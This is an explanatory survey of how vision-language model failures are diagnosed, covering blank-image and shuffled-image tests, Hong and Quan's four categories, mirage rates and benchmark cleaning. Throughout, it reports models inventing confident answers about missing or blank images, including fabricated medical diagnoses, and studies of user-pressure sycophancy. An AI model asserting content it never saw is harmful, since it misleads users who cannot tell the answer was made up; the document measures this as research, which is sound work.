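# Diagnostic categories for failures of vision-language models

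## Where the use of an image can fail, and the categories that follow

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Developers mostly test VLMs on benchmarks that supply an image, a question and a reference answer, and the score is the share of answers that match. A model can often guess the reference answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge, without using the image. Researchers call the answers a model would rate as likely from those two alone its language prior. A wrong answer can have several causes, which need different fixes. Diagnostic categories name these causes, and each comes with a test for whether it applies to a given answer.

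Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, sort every image-question pair into one of four categories. They replace the image with a black one, ask the same question again and record what changes. Earlier versions of the paper, since corrected, counted many explicit refusals as fabricated answers. Understanding these tests requires some knowledge of how a VLM turns an image into text.

### From pixels to an answer

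Most VLMs chain together an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) describes this design, known as late fusion, as the mainstream one. *Molmo2* (2026), the developers' report on one such model, describes a typical version. Software first splits or resizes the picture into crops of a fixed size. The encoder turns each small patch of a crop into a list of numbers, called its features. The connector then pools these features and projects them into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the question's text tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Pictures take up a lot of room in that sequence. In *See, Think, Use* (2026), Ding, Qi and colleagues capped an image at 256 visual tokens in one setting and 2,560 in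 another.

In a late-fusion model, the encoder processes the image without access to the question. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) suspect that VLMs struggle with fine spatial detail because the encoder cannot favour the detail that the question is about. The language model cannot recover what the encoder discards, but it will still write a fluent answer, with or without useful visual tokens.

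The language model writes that answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the sequence. Under greedy decoding, which Hong and Quan use throughout, the software always picks the most probable token. This makes results repeatable, but it can hide how much the image changed the probabilities. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.92 when the model receives a photograph and 0.45 when it receives a black image, and no other word rises above 0.20. The output is "red" both times, although the photograph roughly doubled the word's probability.

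Diagnostic tests therefore read the probabilities as well as the text. This also lets a researcher score a sentence that the model never wrote: feed the sentence in, token by token, and note the probability that the model gave to each token before it arrived. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole sentence, which shrinks with every added word. To compare sentences of different lengths, Hong and Quan take the logarithm of each probability and average:

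$$S = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sentence in tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to the $k$-th token given the image, the question and the earlier tokens. For a three-token sentence with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.92, and the mean per-token log-probability is −1.07. A value closer to zero means the sentence is more probable. If the mean rises by 1 when the image changes, each token becomes about 2.7 times as probable on average. The calculation requires the model's probabilities over its full vocabulary, so Hong and Quan left out closed commercial models.

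### Equal scores, different causes

Hong and Quan put the same 1,000 questions to nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Molmo2-4B, from the Allen Institute for AI, answered 71.3% correctly and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.1%, so the two would rank next to each other on a leaderboard. When Hong and Quan replaced the images with black ones, Molmo2-4B invented an answer to 99.4% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 45.8%.

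A user of Molmo2-4B whose upload had failed would almost never find out from the reply. But a made-up answer to a black image does not prove that the model ignored the photograph when it had one. Erol (2026) argues in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* that a driving assistant that reports it cannot see a stop sign is safer than one that asserts there is none, even if both are wrong equally often.

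The same ambiguity affects single answers. Ding and colleagues point out that a model may answer correctly because it extracted the evidence and reasoned from it, because it guessed, or because it answered from memory despite having the evidence. A developer can't use the score to choose between a better encoder and longer reasoning.

### Three stages and the evidence for each

Hong and Quan divide the use of an image into three steps. The model has to encode the image, the encoded image has to change the probabilities of the next tokens, and the model's final output has to reflect that change. They justify this division by arguing that earlier research had documented a separate symptom at each step, usually with a test set built to expose that symptom alone.

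The best-known demonstration of encoding failures is *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). Many VLMs at the time used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images to captions. The researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, separates clearly (below 0.6). They wrote 300 plain questions about 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, the rate at which guessing would get both questions in a pair right. The VLMs did badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 for two models built on CLIP. This is fair evidence that the loss of detail began in the encoder.

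The second symptom, an answer that hardly depends on the picture, is older than modern VLMs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) examined a popular dataset of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. To balance the dataset, they found a second, similar photograph with a different answer for as many questions as they could. The best model they tested fell from 60.4% accuracy on the original dataset to 54.2% on the balanced one.

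Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many benchmark items needed no image and that some had leaked into training data. *MMGist* (2026) tested five recent models from different providers on questions without the images, and accuracy on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, was 66.7%. Some of those questions give the answer away in their options, and others ask for facts that the models already learned from text.

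Researchers have found evidence of failure at the last step using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activations. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that VLMs answered near chance on visual tasks even though their encoders had the right representations to solve them. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used pictures such as a blue banana. Their probes recovered the colour about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better on things that have a name, even where probes find enough information about the nameless ones.

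A poor result on an easy visual test is therefore weak evidence about the encoder. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models of 2024 whether circles overlap, how often lines cross and similar questions, and the average accuracy was 58%. But probes they trained on the encoders of two small open models reached at least 99.47% accuracy on two of the tasks. Finding where a failure occurs requires measurements at several points in the model. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of probes on the encoder, the projection and the language model's output with the answer the model gives.

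Hong and Quan's third test is narrower than the probing literature that motivates it, because a black image contains no right answer for a model to encode and then override. The test can show at most that the model registers the missing picture and answers anyway. In the corrected paper, they drop the stronger interpretation that evidence relevant to the question survives inside the model and goes unused.

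### The four categories

The scheme applies three tests in order, and each matters only if the pair has passed the one before. The first uses the Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) score to check whether sentences such as "The image is completely black." become more probable when the image is blank. The second uses the Visual Necessity Score (VNS) to measure how far the next-token probabilities shift. The third examines what the model writes.

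| Category | Does a blank image make "the image is blank" more probable? | Do the answer probabilities change? | What does the model do with the blank image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No, or barely | Not considered | Not considered |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Hardly | Not considered |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives a made-up answer |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Says the image is blank, or declines to answer |

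A hypothetical example shows the difference. Four models receive a photograph of a red fire engine and the question "What colour is the fire engine?" All four answer "red" and score full marks. Each then receives the same question with a black image.

| Category | Response to the black image | What the probabilities show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | "The fire engine is red." | "The image is completely black." is no more probable than it was with the photograph |
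| Language shortcut | "The fire engine is red." | That sentence is now far more probable, but "red" has only slipped from 0.92 to 0.90 |
| Visual sycophancy | "The fire engine is yellow." | That sentence is far more probable, and "red" has dropped from 0.92 to 0.30, just behind "yellow" |
| Robust refusal | "The image is completely black, so I cannot tell." | That sentence is far more probable, and the probability has moved from colours to a refusal |

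The first two responses are identical. The third could also have been "red" if "yellow" had been slightly less probable, and its category would have been the same. Only the refusal's category can be identified from the text alone.

A simpler scheme would ask only whether the model noticed the blank image and whether it refused. The second and third fire-engine models both noticed it and did not refuse, so this scheme would group them together, although the photograph had almost no influence on the second and a strong influence on the third. When Hong and Quan dropped the middle test on their data, 1,167 of the 1,672 pairs they had labelled as language shortcuts moved to visual sycophancy and 505 moved to robust refusal. Oddly, then, nearly a third of the language-shortcut pairs end in a refusal, which can happen because the label does not depend on the written response. These refusals may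 have occurred because declining was already fairly probable with the original image.

Hong and Quan separate the two groups because they expect different repairs to work. For a language shortcut, the repair would target the way visual features enter the language model. For visual sycophancy, it would target decoding or the later training that shapes how a model responds, and for perceptual blindness, the encoder. They infer this from the design of the pipeline, and it remains a hypothesis because both training fixes they tried failed. They do not claim that three stages are a universal property of such models, only that using fewer would lose a distinction they care about.

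The term "perceptual blindness" overstates what the test shows. Hong and Quan's table describes it as an encoder failure, but their probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models, including Molmo2-4B, which accounts for 86% of the perceptual-blindness cases. The difference evidently reaches the language model but does not markedly raise the probability that the model reports it.

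Across all 9,000 pairs (1,000 questions for each of nine models), 5.6% fall under perceptual blindness, 18.6% under language shortcut, 28.1% under visual sycophancy and 47.8% under robust refusal. The two models with nearly equal accuracy differ sharply in perceptual blindness, which covers 42.8% of Molmo2-4B's pairs and 0.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Hong and Quan describe the Qwen model as failing at the last stage, which slightly oversimplifies the results, since its language shortcuts (27.5%) slightly outnumber its cases of visual sycophancy (25.5%).

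### Labels for the error, the stage and the pressure

Many other taxonomies serve a different purpose. The most common kind classifies failures by the visible error. Erol distinguishes Object Blindness (the model misses a prominent object), Semantic Drift (right object, wrong colour or action) and Prior Bias (a plausible answer unrelated to the picture), and adds one label for spatial errors and one for errors that fit nowhere else. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses twelve labels, among them counting, spatial relations, reading text in the image and failure to follow the requested format. Such labels are easy to assign, because a judge often needs only the question, the reference answer and the response. Developers can use them to decide which kinds of question to collect more of, and users can use them to decide which kinds of answer to double-check.

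Error labels reveal little about the cause of a failure. Ding and colleagues showed a model a picture of a pig edited to have a fifth leg. When asked to draw a box around each leg, the model boxed all five, but when asked how many legs there were, it answered four. The error label would be "wrong count", the same as for a model that never detected the fifth leg.

Schemes that label the stage address this. Ding and colleagues sort answers into five outcomes. A correct answer is "genuine" if the model's boxes are right and "right without seeing" if they are wrong. A wrong answer is a "see error" if the boxes are wrong. If the boxes are right, the researchers replace the image with a written description. A model that still fails has made a "think error", and one that now succeeds had "seen but not used" the evidence. The method needs two extra questions per item and no access to the model's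 internals. It also shows a weakness of blank-image tests. In the pig example, the answer changed when the researchers substituted a grey image, so a blank-image test would count the picture as used. But the answer depended only on the presence of a pig, and the leg in question had no effect.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) labels only wrong answers and sorts them into three classes. Prior-Override covers errors in the direction of the model's habitual answer, such as "yes" for a model that says yes too often. The remaining errors count as Encoded-but-Disconnected if the middle layers carried the right answer and as Perception Failure if they did not. The paper defines its labels "operationally, not interpretively", which is good practice for any such scheme. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) similarly separates perceptual failure from "process failure", in which a model recognises the evidence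 but its decision does not follow from it. Stage labels are the appropriate ones for choosing a repair, but they require additional queries or access to probabilities and activations.

Whether a label describes mostly the model or mostly the question depends on the kind of scheme. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) assigned a primary cause to 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. The cause varied with the type of task and with whether the material was a still image or a video, but hardly at all with the model. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Hong and Quan, however, found that their categories were strongly model-specific. The two results are compatible because the first concerns mistakes about real scenes and the second concerns behaviour when the scene is missing, which a developer's choices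 about refusal can affect more. Still, reliance on the image also depends partly on the question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurred the relevant region of each picture and ranked items by how much the answer changed. Different models' rankings correlated at 0.40 on average, so models partly overlap in the items on which they ignore the image.

A third family of labels classifies errors by the pressure that produced them. Shah (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, tested twelve models with 76,800 two-turn prompts in which the user tries to talk the model out of what the image shows. The prompts are sorted into five categories of manipulation and ten levels of difficulty. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for the effect of such pressure in the model's written reasoning as well as in its final answer. These labels help predict which conversations will go wrong after release.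 They don't identify what happened inside the model, and they don't apply to the fire-engine example, where there was no pressure.

### Blindness, neglect and sycophancy

Three words recur across this literature with shifting meanings, and a reader who compares figures from two papers can easily compare different things.

"Blindness" is the term used least consistently. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues use it for failing at fine geometry, while *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses it for a pair of images that an encoder confuses. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use "perceptual blindness" for an encoder that misses the detail in question, and conclude that their models do not suffer from it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) borrows from the psychology of attention. It tested models on medical scans with a translucent disc added, and models told to count ribs mentioned the disc in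 0 to 70% of cases, against 67 to 96% for models told to describe everything. From here on, "perceptual blindness" has only Hong and Quan's meaning, which is that blanking the image does not make the model appreciably more likely to say that the image is blank. A model that is not perceptually blind in this sense can still be unable to tell whether two circles touch.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, use "modality neglect" broadly, to cover question-answering models that ignore the picture, audio models that ignore the voice and robot controllers that ignore the instruction. Tanaka, Nishimura and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Visual Neglect*, use "neglect" to mean that a model ignores example images in the prompt, and they argue that this is the optimal policy when the examples add nothing to the text. Hong and Quan describe the language shortcut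 as visual neglect, and the term has that meaning here.

"Sycophancy" ordinarily involves another person. *PENDULUM* (2025) defines it in models that handle images as contradicting the visual evidence to agree with what the user has said. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) extends the term to grader models that give high marks without visual grounds. Hong and Quan's protocol includes no user opinion for the model to agree with. They chose "visual sycophancy" because the model gives the kind of answer a user would expect, and they note that "visual akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, would fit equally well. Visual sycophancy therefore means that a model makes up an answer to a blank image even though the image registered and changed the model's probabilities. User-pressure sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct reading of the image because the user asserts something else, needs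 a separate test.

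## Choosing what to show the model in place of the image

Hong and Quan categorize failures by what changes when a black image replaces the photograph. Other replacements are just as easy to make, and the same model's diagnosis can change with the replacement.

| Replacement | What the model receives | What the comparison with the original isolates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | The question alone | Everything the image adds, including its mere presence | Some models return nothing |
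| Black frame | A black picture of the same size | The content of the picture | Looks like no ordinary photograph |
| Grey fill | Uniform mid-grey over all or part of the picture | The content of the whole picture or of one region | Also looks artificial |
| Gaussian noise | Random pixel values around mid-grey | The content, with some variation in brightness left in | A model may read texture into it |
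| Shuffled image | A picture from another question in the same benchmark | Dependence on this picture as opposed to any picture of its kind | The original answer may also fit the new picture |
| Conflict image | A real photograph with none of the objects in the question | Willingness to assert objects that are absent | Requires a reliable list of the objects in each picture |
| Random crop | A piece of the same picture from a random place | The content of the region that mattered | May include the evidence by accident |

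### Broken pictures and wrong pictures

Leaving the image out reproduces a failed upload and can be done through any interface, but it doesn't work with every model. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models for the size of everyday objects in photographs. Molmo-7B-D returned an empty reply to every question that came without a picture, so they gave it a plain grey one. Leaving the image out also removes the visual tokens, and a model may answer differently because its input has an unfamiliar shape. A black or grey image avoids this problem by keeping the tokens and removing only the content.

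The same experiment shows how a model's own image-free score can make a benchmark seem to depend on images more than it does. Given only the question text, ChatGPT 5.5 came within 10% of the tape-measured size on 36.9% of 331 questions about cluttered scenes. The best open models reached 30.8% with the photographs, and one human volunteer reached 39.3%. A developer should therefore judge a benchmark by the image-free score of the strongest available language model, and use a model's own image-free score only to judge that model.

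Hong and Quan make noise images by drawing pixel values from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 50, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They describe the result as having natural low-level statistics, but random noise lacks the similarity between neighbouring pixels found in photographs, so it is better understood as a second kind of broken picture.

A real picture that belongs to another question is harder to reject because nothing about it looks broken. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares blank frames with wrong pictures, some from the same field as the right one and some from another. After retraining, the models stopped making up answers to blank frames. The remaining failures were concentrated on wrong pictures from the same field, so a test using only blank frames would have missed them.

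Shuffling images has a weakness, because the replacement may have the same correct answer as the original. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads both correctly gives the same answer twice. Researchers still score responses to the replacement against the original answer. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) therefore treats accuracy with a replacement image as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about the right answer for that image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds a test with images that are easy to confuse with the original, which checks for finer discrimination than a random swap does.

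For conflict images, Hong and Quan used another VLM to list the objects in each photograph, then paired each question with a photograph containing none of the objects it mentioned. They counted how often a model's answer still asserted that the missing objects were present. Molmo2-4B did this in 37.1% of cases, but invented an answer for almost every black frame. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate rose from 1.1% on black frames to 14.3% on conflict images. Results on black frames therefore don't reliably predict results on conflict images.

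### Crops returned by a tool

Some VLMs can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. For these models, the experimenter replaces the crop and leaves the original picture in view. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop that six such models requested. They preferred a random crop of the same shape, because it comes from the same picture and looks like something the tool could return. They also tried noise and black images. The comparison used V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photographs.

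| Model | Accuracy with the real crops (%) | With random crops | With noise | With black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 82.9 |

DeepEyes did equally well whatever the tool returned. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 60.7 points with the random crop and by 29.3 with the black one. Wang and colleagues explain that the Qwen models recognise a blank crop as a fault but rely on a plausible but wrong one. In one transcript, Qwen3-VL-8B apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original picture.

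The noise results don't fit this explanation well, since noise is hardly plausible but still lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 62.3 points. The number of unfinished runs fits the results better. Each model could make at most 12 calls, and the researchers counted a run that reached the limit without an answer as wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B reached the limit in 59.2% of runs with random crops, 64.4% with noise and 26.2% with black. When they forced it to answer at that point, its accuracy with random crops rose from 30.4% to 73.0%. So about 43 of the 60.7 points it lost with random crops came from missing answers, and only the remaining 18.1 could reflect lost evidence.

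Random crops are more informative when everything else stays fixed. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues froze a model's text just after a tool call and measured the gap in probability between the right answer option and the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, the real crop widened this gap by an average of 0.412 compared with no crop, but an irrelevant crop, used like a placebo, widened it by 0.359. The real crop's content therefore contributed only about 0.05, which a comparison with no crop alone would not have shown. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly the whole effect came from the content.

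Even Qwen3-VL-8B benefited from few of its calls. In 70.7% of its runs on V*, either it was almost certain of the right answer before the first call, or no crop had a noticeable effect. The tool raised its overall accuracy by 6.9 points, and nearly all of the gain came from the 20.9% of runs in which it used the crops well and stopped in time.

### Black frames against noise

Hong and Quan repeated their main experiment with noise in place of the black frames. The totals across all nine models changed moderately, but the results for individual models changed a great deal.

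| Model | Invents an answer: black (%) | Invents an answer: noise | Visual sycophancy: black | Visual sycophancy: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 71.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 9.4 | 40.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 57.8 | 34.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 25.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| All nine models | 46.6 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 21.5 |

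Pixtral-12B shows nearly three times as much visual sycophancy as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on black frames, but less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on noise. Some of the shift in the last two columns could come from the wording of the test, because the noise version replaces sentences such as "The image is completely black." with "The image appears to be noise." However, the share of invented answers does not involve those sentences, and it moves in the same direction for all the models in the table, so the models did reply differently to the two kinds of image.

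The choice of replacement image also affects conclusions about model size. Hong and Quan report that visual sycophancy rises with size within the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 25.5% in the 7B model to 40.1% in the 72B model. That holds for black frames, but with noise the figure falls from 46.2% to 6.9%, so the claim needs to specify the stimulus.

They argue that their findings are not artefacts of the black frame, because the rates of invented answers under black and noise correlate at 0.37. That correlation shows that the two tests have something in common, but it gives little support to any one model's rate. Other results vary less with the replacement. The two Qwen3-VL models refuse in more than 90% of cases under both, and Molmo2-4B has by far the most perceptual blindness under both. The shifts in next-token probabilities under black and noise correlate at 0.896. How much a model depends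 on the image is therefore more stable across replacements than whether it refuses or invents an answer.

A developer who can test only two replacements would do best to use one broken picture and one real but wrong picture. It would be best to add a second broken picture before calling a particular model sycophantic.

### Questions about an image that does not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of questions asked without images. It defines a "mirage" as a reply that describes an image nobody supplied and expresses no doubt about it. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models received each question with no picture and no hint that one was missing. If a question could make sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, the researchers added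 "Answer based on the image."

GPT-5 judged the replies and flagged every one that mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies it did not flag. This rule is a little too broad, because a reply that declined to interpret an X-ray on the grounds that the model is not a doctor would count as a mirage.

The study tested seven frontier models released in 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), and each had an average mirage rate above 60%. University of Virginia teaching notes on the study list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction of the kind evaluators commonly use, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models reached 90 to 100%.

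The models detected the missing picture more often in their consumer chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces the study used. Most of that advantage disappeared when a line stated that the message had one attachment. An application that adds such a line automatically and then loses the file would create the same conditions.

The replies were specific. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. The researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It reported disease much more often than a normal finding, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

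There is less evidence on models released since then. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. A quarter of their 19,004 test cases had the right picture. The rest had a black frame or a wrong picture, from either the same field or another one. The reported mirage rates, 57.3 to 75.0%, are shares of all the cases, including those with the right picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The models answered between 76% and 100% of the cases that called for a refusal. These figures are not comparable with the Phantom-0 rates, because every case came with some picture, but they do show that models newer than those of 2025 still have the problem, at least under an ordinary prompt.

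Asadi and colleagues then asked how well models do on existing benchmarks without the pictures. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Four models on six benchmarks averaged 70 to 80%. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The researchers add that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images. Their later counts contradict this in two cases. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32.1%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. With images it reached 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points. The gain also exceeded the image-free score on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions.

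A high mirage score is also less serious than it sounds, because the formula doesn't correct for chance guessing. A model that scores 65% on yes/no questions with the images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, has a mirage score of 77%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions by the same question-writers. The result therefore shows that much of ReXVQA can be answered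 from its wording, and it provides almost no evidence about the ability to read X-rays.

Finally, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell in most categories across three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better in 23 subjects when it was not told, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that a model that assumes an image exists can exploit cues it does not use when it knowingly guesses. This is possible, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for traces of mirages in models' activations, but the new prompt also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers by itself. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that need no image. Whatever the explanation for the lower accuracy, this method can miss some of those questions,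 so builders should remove the image without changing the prompt.

### Measures that need only the answers

The mirage score requires nothing but right and wrong answers, so it works on closed models. So do three measures that compare the correct image with a shuffled one. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply them to medical questions:

- The accuracy difference is the accuracy with the correct image minus the accuracy with the shuffled image.
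- The visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly only with the correct image.
- The visual-harm rate is the share that it answers correctly only with the shuffled image.

The accuracy difference always equals the benefit rate minus the harm rate. An example with invented counts shows why it helps to report all three. Two models each answer 100 four-option questions.

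| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both images | 35 | 44 |
| Right only with the correct image | 29 | 20 |
| Right only with the shuffled image | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong with both images | 27 | 36 |

Both models score 64% with the correct images and 44% with the shuffled ones, a difference of 20 points. If both also answer 48 questions correctly without any image, both have a mirage score of 75%. But model A has a benefit rate of 29% and a harm rate of 9%, while model B has a benefit rate of 20% and a harm rate of 0%.

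Model A's harm rate could come from random guessing rather than from images that mislead it. The model could be guessing on 48 of the questions and guessing again whenever the image changes. A guess among four options is right for the first image and wrong for the second with a probability of 1/4 × 3/4, which gives nine of the 48 questions on average. The reverse happens equally often. Luck would then account for all nine questions in the harm rate and for nine of the 29 in the benefit rate. Subtracting the harm rate from the benefit rate cancels these lucky answers, which is the main reason to keep the accuracy difference.

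Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One version, which had further training on medical text without images, scored 56% on PathVQA with the correct images and 65% with shuffled ones. They interpret this as evidence that the model uses shortcuts in the text and that the correct image disrupts them. But 100 questions are too few to measure this difference reliably. The 95% confidence interval (correct minus shuffled) runs from −21 to +5 points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

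They also record how often the answer changes when the image does, whether the answer is correct or not. On VQA-RAD, a version trained further on medical images had a larger accuracy difference than the original model (17 points against 9) but changed its answer less often (29% against 43%). An unchanged answer may still be right for both images, particularly on a yes/no question, so a low rate of change is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

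Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, used a larger sample to study how further training affects a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The test used 2,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a dataset about figures from medical papers. The model answered each question with the correct image, with no image and with a shuffled image, before and after training on 10,000 similar questions. Each question kept the same shuffled image throughout, so changes in the model's answers could not be due to a different replacement image.

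| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the correct image | 51.70 | 52.80 |
| Accuracy with no image | 36.45 | 36.20 |
| Accuracy with a shuffled image | 31.25 | 34.55 |
| Correct minus no image (points) | 15.25 | 16.60 |
| Correct minus shuffled (points) | 20.45 | 18.25 |
| Visual-benefit rate | 29.05 | 26.65 |
| Visual-harm rate | 8.60 | 8.40 |

After training, the model seems to depend on the image more if the baseline is no image, but less if the baseline is a shuffled image. Both changes are small, and the interval for the second just includes zero. Still, two laboratories that each ran one of these comparisons could publish opposite conclusions about the same model.

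The accuracy figures suggest why. Before training, accuracy was lower with a wrong image than with no image, presumably because the model used the wrong image to answer. After training, the wrong image lowered accuracy by less. The model may have become better at ignoring irrelevant images, or it may have come to rely more on the wording of the questions. The share of questions answered correctly under all three conditions rose by 3.2 points, which favours the second explanation.

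The image also became useful on 155 questions and stopped being useful on 203, changes that mostly cancel out in the small totals. When Wang extended the training to the connector, and then to the image encoder too, accuracy with the correct image fell by about 1.6 points compared with training the language model alone. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers left both accuracy and the benefit rate almost unchanged.

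The same comparison works when the image is removed. *JMed48k* (2026) gave 20 models questions from Japanese medical licensing exams with and without their images. Open general-purpose models such as Qwen3.5 VL answered about 20% of the questions correctly only with the image, and 7 to 10% only without it. Proprietary models gained more correct answers from the image and lost fewer. Most of the medical models' accuracy came from questions they answered correctly with or without the image. On questions whose options appear only in the image, the medical models scored no better than chance.

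### Removing the questions that models can guess

If many questions in a benchmark need no image, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this called B-Clean, which has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions that each one answers correctly.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one list.
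3. As an option, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete whatever it can answer too.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with their images.

The researchers applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, these models answered 456, 468 and 335 of the 1,042 questions without images. Together they answered 802 different questions, which left 240. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full benchmark but 15.4% on those 240 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 63.5% to 22.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%.

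MicroVQA has up to five options per question, so random choice should give about 20%. A score of 15.4% means 37 right answers, compared with 48 expected by chance. A result that low would occur by luck only about 4% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive. One objection to B-Clean is that deleting every question that some model guessed right may leave a set in which the wording points to a wrong answer. In that case, even a model with ordinary abilities would be expected to score this low.

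A simple calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with five options each, and a model gets nothing from the images and picks the same options with or without them. It answers 20 questions correctly by luck. B-Clean deletes those 20, and the model scores 0% on the remaining 80. The floor after cleaning is therefore between 0% and 20%, depending on how consistently the model repeats its guesses. A score of 15.4% may mean that GPT-5.1 did use some of the images.

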